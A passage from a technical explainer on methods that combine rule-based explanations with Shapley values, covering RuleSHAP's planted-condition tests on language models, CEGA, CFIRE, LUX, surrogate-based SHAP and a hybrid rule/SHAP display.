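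Tree depth limits how many features can interact, so the R package glex, which plantedml distributes, does not report interactions among more features than the maximum depth of an XGBoost model's trees. Any such values would be rounding errors. Liu and colleagues suggest a stricter limit for readability. An analyst can keep only the individual effects and pairwise interactions, then report how far their sum differs on average from the full model's output. A small difference would justify leaving out the rest. For parity of ten features, the difference would be as large as possible, because the model's entire effect is one interaction among all ten.

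## Does combining rules and Shapley values help?

A rule gives the conditions for a prediction but not how much each feature contributes to it, which a Shapley value measures without giving any conditions. Several methods are designed to provide both, usually by using Shapley values to help choose the features in the rules. It is hard to tell whether they succeed when nobody knows what the black box does, so Sovrano planted conditions in language models and checked which methods found them.

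### A test with planted conditions

The experiment used five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Each model generated thousands of topics about climate, health and gender equality, and rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary it was. It then wrote an explanation of each topic. If a topic's ratings met a planted condition, Sovrano added an instruction that changed the style of the explanation.

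Software scored each explanation for length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. A language model judge scored it for biased framing, information overload and oversimplification. The methods under test therefore used only numbers, with 11 ratings as inputs and one score as the output.

| Type of condition | Planted condition | Instructed effect | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | commonality at most 4 | one sentence instead of several paragraphs | 3 |
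| Conjunctive | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | several paragraphs, with negative framing if positivity is at least 4 | 5 |
| Non-convex | as above, plus interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | as above, plus convoluted language | 6 |

Each of the 14 pairs links a condition to one score it should affect. The last type is called non-convex because no single range can include the ratings 1, 3 and 5 without also including 2 and 4.

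Every method returned a ranked list, which Sovrano scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Let r(g) be the position of the first correct answer for pair g. Then

RR@k(g) = 1/r(g) if r(g) ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

and MRR@k is the average of RR@k(g) over the pairs. For example, correct answers in positions 1, 3 and 12 give an MRR@10 of (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 0.44. MRR@1 is simply the share of pairs with a correct answer in first place.

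These are the MRR@1 results, averaged over the five language models. RuleSHAP is Sovrano's combination of SHAP and RuleFit.

| Method | Correct answer | Single-feature | Conjunctive | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | exact rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | exact rule | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Global SHAP | a feature in the condition | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| RuleSHAP | exact rule | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

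SHAP had an easier task than the other methods. It got credit for naming a feature in the planted condition, while a rule had to have the right features, equivalent thresholds and the right output score. The figures therefore don't show that SHAP was better than RuleFit at finding conjunctive conditions. Even when commonality was the only feature in the condition, SHAP never ranked it first for three of the five language models.

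The comparison between RuleFit and RuleSHAP is fairer because both had to find exact rules. RuleSHAP ranked an exact rule first in 40 of 70 cases (14 pairs in each of five models), and RuleFit did so in 22. But 13 of RuleSHAP's 18 extra successes came from the language-model judge's scores. On the other scores, RuleSHAP succeeded in 22 of 30 cases and RuleFit in 17. Sovrano treats the judge's scores as supplementary because the judge may be biased, so the smaller difference is the safer estimate.

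### Finding the condition and finding the cases

A rule can pick out the right topics without stating the planted condition. For example, if most positive topics have a low negativity rating, a rule about negativity may select nearly the same topics as one about positivity. Sovrano therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure functional fidelity, which is how closely the topics selected by a rule match those that met the planted condition. A coefficient of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than chance.

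The median for the top-ranked rule was 0.76 with RuleSHAP and 0.75 with RuleFit. For the top ten rules combined, it was 0.83 and 0.82, respectively. RuleSHAP's advantage is therefore in stating the condition, which would help an auditor who wants to know why certain topics get unusual treatment but hardly helps someone who only needs to predict which topics will get it.

The auditor would also have many rules to read. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 per language model, only 12% fewer in total than RuleFit, and many were variations of one another. For example, the top rule for the length of GPT-4o's explanations under the non-convex instructions correctly predicted longer text when commonality was low and positivity was high. Three of the next four rules repeated these two conditions and added others.

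A rule can also identify which cases to intervene on, which a feature ranking cannot do. In a test without planted conditions, RuleSHAP produced a rule that Llama 3.1 8B wrote more subjectively about topics it rated as dense, uncommon and negative. When Sovrano asked for a neutral tone on the 173 topics that met the rule, the average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. However, the same request might have worked equally well on other topics, so the drop doesn't confirm the rule.

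### How RuleSHAP uses Shapley values

RuleSHAP first calculates Shapley values for every topic and gives each feature a weight:

ρᵢ = (mean of |φᵢ| + standard deviation of |φᵢ|) / (sum of the same quantity over all features)

Adding the standard deviation to the average raises the scores of features that matter greatly for a few inputs. In the earlier example, two features had the same average, though one contributed 0.5 for one person in 50 and the other contributed 0.01 for everyone. The first now scores 0.08 and the second 0.01.

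The weights then affect how RuleSHAP grows its boosted trees. At each level of a tree, XGBoost considers only about one feature, chosen at random with odds that depend on the weights. The paths in these trees supply the candidate rules. Finally, RuleSHAP selects rules with a modified version of RuleFit's penalty:

λ Σ |aₖ| / (ρ̄ₖ + ε)

Here aₖ is the coefficient of rule k, ρ̄ₖ is the average weight of the features in the rule, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Rules built from important features get a smaller penalty, so RuleSHAP is more likely to keep them. It ranks the rules it keeps by the size of their coefficients alone, so unlike RuleFit's importance formula, it doesn't rank a rule lower for applying to few inputs.

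Sovrano tested versions of the algorithm without each use of the weights. Converted into cases out of 70, the results were:

| Version | Exact rule ranked first |
|---|---|
| RuleFit | 22 |
| RuleFit with XGBoost, no Shapley values | 13 |
| RuleSHAP without weighted trees | 13 |
| RuleSHAP without the weighted penalty | 33 |
| Full RuleSHAP | 40 |

Most of the gain came from the weighted trees. The weighted penalty added nothing without them, probably because it can only choose among rules the trees have already produced. SHAP doesn't have to rank the right feature first for the method to help, since the weights only change how likely the trees are to use each feature. For Llama 3.1 70B, SHAP never ranked commonality first in the single-feature cases, but RuleSHAP still recovered two of the three exact rules.

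The loan classifier shows a drawback. Its Shapley values over all eight applicants give weights of 0.51 for A and 0.24 each for B and C. Two pairs of rules reproduce the classifier exactly, as described earlier. With λ = 1 and ε close to 0, their penalties are:

| Rules and coefficients | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| "A" (+1); "A, not B and not C" (−1) | 2 | 4.9 |
| "A and B" (+1); "A, not B and C" (+1) | 2 | 5.6 |

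RuleFit treats the pairs equally, but RuleSHAP favours the first because "A" contains only the most important feature. The approved applicant would then see the rule "A", although a stable income is not enough for approval. Shapley values measure average influence, so using them can make the algorithm less likely to select a combination that guarantees the outcome. The final explanation also omits the Shapley values, and the only amounts it gives are the rules' coefficients, which still depend on the rules selected.

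### General rules from local explanations

Another approach explains many individual predictions and looks for patterns in the explanations. *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2022) introduces CEGA, which can start with SHAP, LIME or Anchors. For SHAP, CEGA lists the top-ranked feature values that support each class. It then applies association rule mining, which finds items that often occur together.

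By default, CEGA produces "characteristic" rules, which run from the class to the conditions. The confidence of a characteristic rule is the share of cases in the class that meet the conditions, whereas the confidence of a normal rule is, among cases that meet the conditions, the share that belong to the class.

With SHAP, CEGA produced these characteristic rules for a boosted-tree model of German credit data:

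| Class | Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| bad credit risk | purpose is education | 99.3% |
| bad credit risk | purpose is a new car | 98.7% |
| good credit risk | purpose is a used car | 99.3% |

The first two percentages describe explanations rather than applicants, because a loan in these data has only one purpose. When a loan is not for education and SHAP counts that in the applicant's favour, CEGA records "education" as evidence for the opposite class. The first rule therefore means that SHAP almost always treated education as a point against the applicant. Someone who reads it as an ordinary rule will wrongly conclude that nearly all bad risks borrowed for education. The rule also no longer shows how much education counted.

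CEGA produces short rule sets. On 20 datasets, using Anchors for the local explanations, it needed 3 to 20 rules, while Anchors alone needed 9 to 842. The two did not differ significantly in fidelity, measured by how well each set of rules ranked inputs by the model's predicted class. But Alkhatib and colleagues used a statistical classifier, naive Bayes, to combine the rules into predictions. A person reading the list would have to combine the rules in a similar way to reach the same fidelity.

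*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) later tested CEGA on neural networks trained on seven two-class datasets and found much lower fidelity. On blood-donor data, CEGA's average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 0.09. Alkhatib and colleagues had reported 0.83 on blood-donor data with SHAP. The two results are not directly comparable because Alkhatib and colleagues explained boosted trees, but the gap suggests that CEGA's performance depends heavily on the setup.

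CFIRE, the alternative that Müller and colleagues propose, also mines local explanations but builds its rules from the inputs themselves. It works in four steps for each class:

- It lists the features that account for more than 1% of the total absolute attribution for each input.
- It finds groups of features that are often important together. It keeps only "closed" groups, meaning that adding any other feature would reduce the number of inputs in which the whole group is important.
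- For each group, it draws the smallest box of feature values around the inputs concerned. If the box contains too many inputs from other classes, a decision tree divides it.
- It selects a small set of boxes that together cover the class. Each box is a rule.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. It failed to produce adequate rules for every class in only 13 cases. Anchors failed in 564 when limited to the same number of rules. Without that limit, Anchors failed in 65 cases and needed 2.2 times as many rules on average.

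CFIRE was reliable partly because it tried three sources of local explanations (KernelSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients) and kept the most accurate rules. Integrated gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. With KernelSHAP alone, CFIRE failed on 95 networks, more than with LIME or integrated gradients alone, and on one dataset of radar signals it succeeded for only one of the 50 networks.

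The choice of attribution method can also change the explanation without changing its fidelity much. For one network trained on the blood-donor data, the LIME-based rule for donors required a recent donation and a donated total above 1,250, while the rule based on integrated gradients required only a total above 4,625. The two complete rule sets had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.89. CFIRE's rules therefore reflect the disagreements between attribution methods, and its selection by accuracy doesn't establish which features the network relies on.

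CFIRE also discards the amounts and signs of the Shapley values. In the loan example, every feature accounts for at least 1/13 of the total absolute attribution for every applicant, so all of them pass the 1% threshold. This includes collateral for the approved applicant, to whom it is irrelevant. The Shapley values therefore add nothing, and the decision tree has to find all the conditions itself.

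Adding irrelevant features to a rule makes it narrower. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes PHAR, a method for time series that keeps the readings with the largest absolute SHAP values and finds a range for each that preserves the prediction. PHAR can also merge rules from different sources. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025), one rule that merged Anchors with SHAP had 16 conditions and was right in every case it covered, but covered only 2% of the data. Merging *if A and B, approve* with all three of the loan applicant's Shapley features would give *if A, B and not C, approve*, which would reduce coverage from 1/4 to 1/8 without improving precision.

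### A local tree guided by SHAP

LUX, from Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, uses the amounts instead of discarding them. It fits a decision tree around one input and chooses each test by

information gain × average absolute Shapley value

Information gain measures how much a test reduces the mixture of classes, much like the Gini index. The added factor can remove an irrelevant condition. Suppose LUX explains why the loan applicant was approved by comparing them with the three people who differ from them in exactly one feature. The classifier approves two of these four people and refuses the other two.

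| Feature | Information gain | Average absolute Shapley value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.375 | 0.117 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.188 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.039 |

For an ordinary tree, the three tests are equally good. If it happened to test C first, the applicant's rule would include the irrelevant condition "not C". LUX tests A first and then B, and returns *if A and B, approve*. This works only when the Shapley values are highest for the decisive features. LUX would be less likely to test a decisive feature whose positive and negative contributions cancel, as they do in the small tree of Létoffé and colleagues.

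LUX also uses SHAP to generate extra inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, though it mostly relies on real data. It can test a weighted combination of two features, which suits sloping boundaries but makes the rule harder to read. Like LORE, it takes counterfactual rules from the same tree.

Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE, Anchors and a similar method called EXPLAN on 57 datasets. LUX had an average rank of 3.40 for fidelity and 3.53 for simplicity, where 4 is the best possible, and was significantly ahead of the others on both. It also used features with high SHAP importance more consistently, but it is partly designed to do so. The methods also choose neighbouring inputs differently, so the ranks do not show how much of the improvement came from Shapley values.

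A small user study compared LUX's rules with and without charts among 19 people with basic knowledge of data science, and both groups did about equally well. Everyone had rules from LUX, so this study also could not show whether people understand SHAP-guided rules better than ordinary ones. LUX is also slow on large datasets because each explanation requires Shapley values, a search for neighbours and a clustering of the data.

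### Shapley values from a surrogate

Another way to combine the two is to calculate Shapley values from a surrogate. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) is an early example. If the surrogate is a small tree, TreeSHAP can calculate its values exactly and quickly, and the same tree provides rules. Both explanations then describe the surrogate. As with the surrogate "approve if A", the rules and Shapley values can be consistent with each other and both be wrong about the classifier.

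The surrogate can also approximate the value function v(S) instead of the classifier, as in the newer sampling method above. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes this as a recent combination of exact calculation and estimation. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses this approach to divide credit among the people who contributed training data to an image generator. It fits boosted trees to a sample of v(S) values and runs TreeSHAP on them. The results add up to the difference in the trees' output, which may not equal the difference in v(S).

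In the loan example, the best tree with a single test tests whether A is known. It predicts an approval rate of 26/32 if A is known and 13/32 if not. Its Shapley values for the approved applicant are therefore 13/32 for A and 0 for B and C, which add up to 13/32 instead of the correct 20/32. Either a deeper tree or that method's sampling correction would remove the error. Such trees reduce the computation needed for Shapley values but don't provide rules for the classifier, because they test which features are known rather than what their values are.

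*ϕ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines SHAP with a linear surrogate instead of rules. It selects features by average absolute SHAP value, fits a linear model to the black box's output, and reports the model's coefficients, fidelity and stability. It also proves that a feature can rank first by SHAP and have a coefficient of zero, for example when the output rises equally as the feature moves above or below its average. The coefficient then shows no overall direction, but a rule could state that both very low and very high values raise the output.

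### Showing both explanations

Analysts can also show rules and Shapley values side by side without merging them. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2025) did this in *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations* for a random forest that classified the movements of 71 fishing vessels. A heatmap for a given class showed which ranges of each feature appeared in the forest's rules, and a bar beside each row showed the feature's average SHAP value for that class.

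Distance from port appeared in many of the rules for vessels moving forward, but its SHAP value was low. The researchers suggest that the feature helped exclude vessels near a port without being central to the classification. Counting rules alone would have overstated its importance, and SHAP values alone would not have shown where the forest used it.

The display still depended on 8,956 rules. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues had started with 9,939, removed contradictory and redundant ones, and then removed 559 that had low accuracy or conflicted with expert knowledge. This made the rules more plausible, but an auditor may need to see the ones that conflict with expert knowledge. The heatmap also described the edited set of rules, while the SHAP values described the original forest. The researchers did not test whether people understood the forest better with both explanations than with one.
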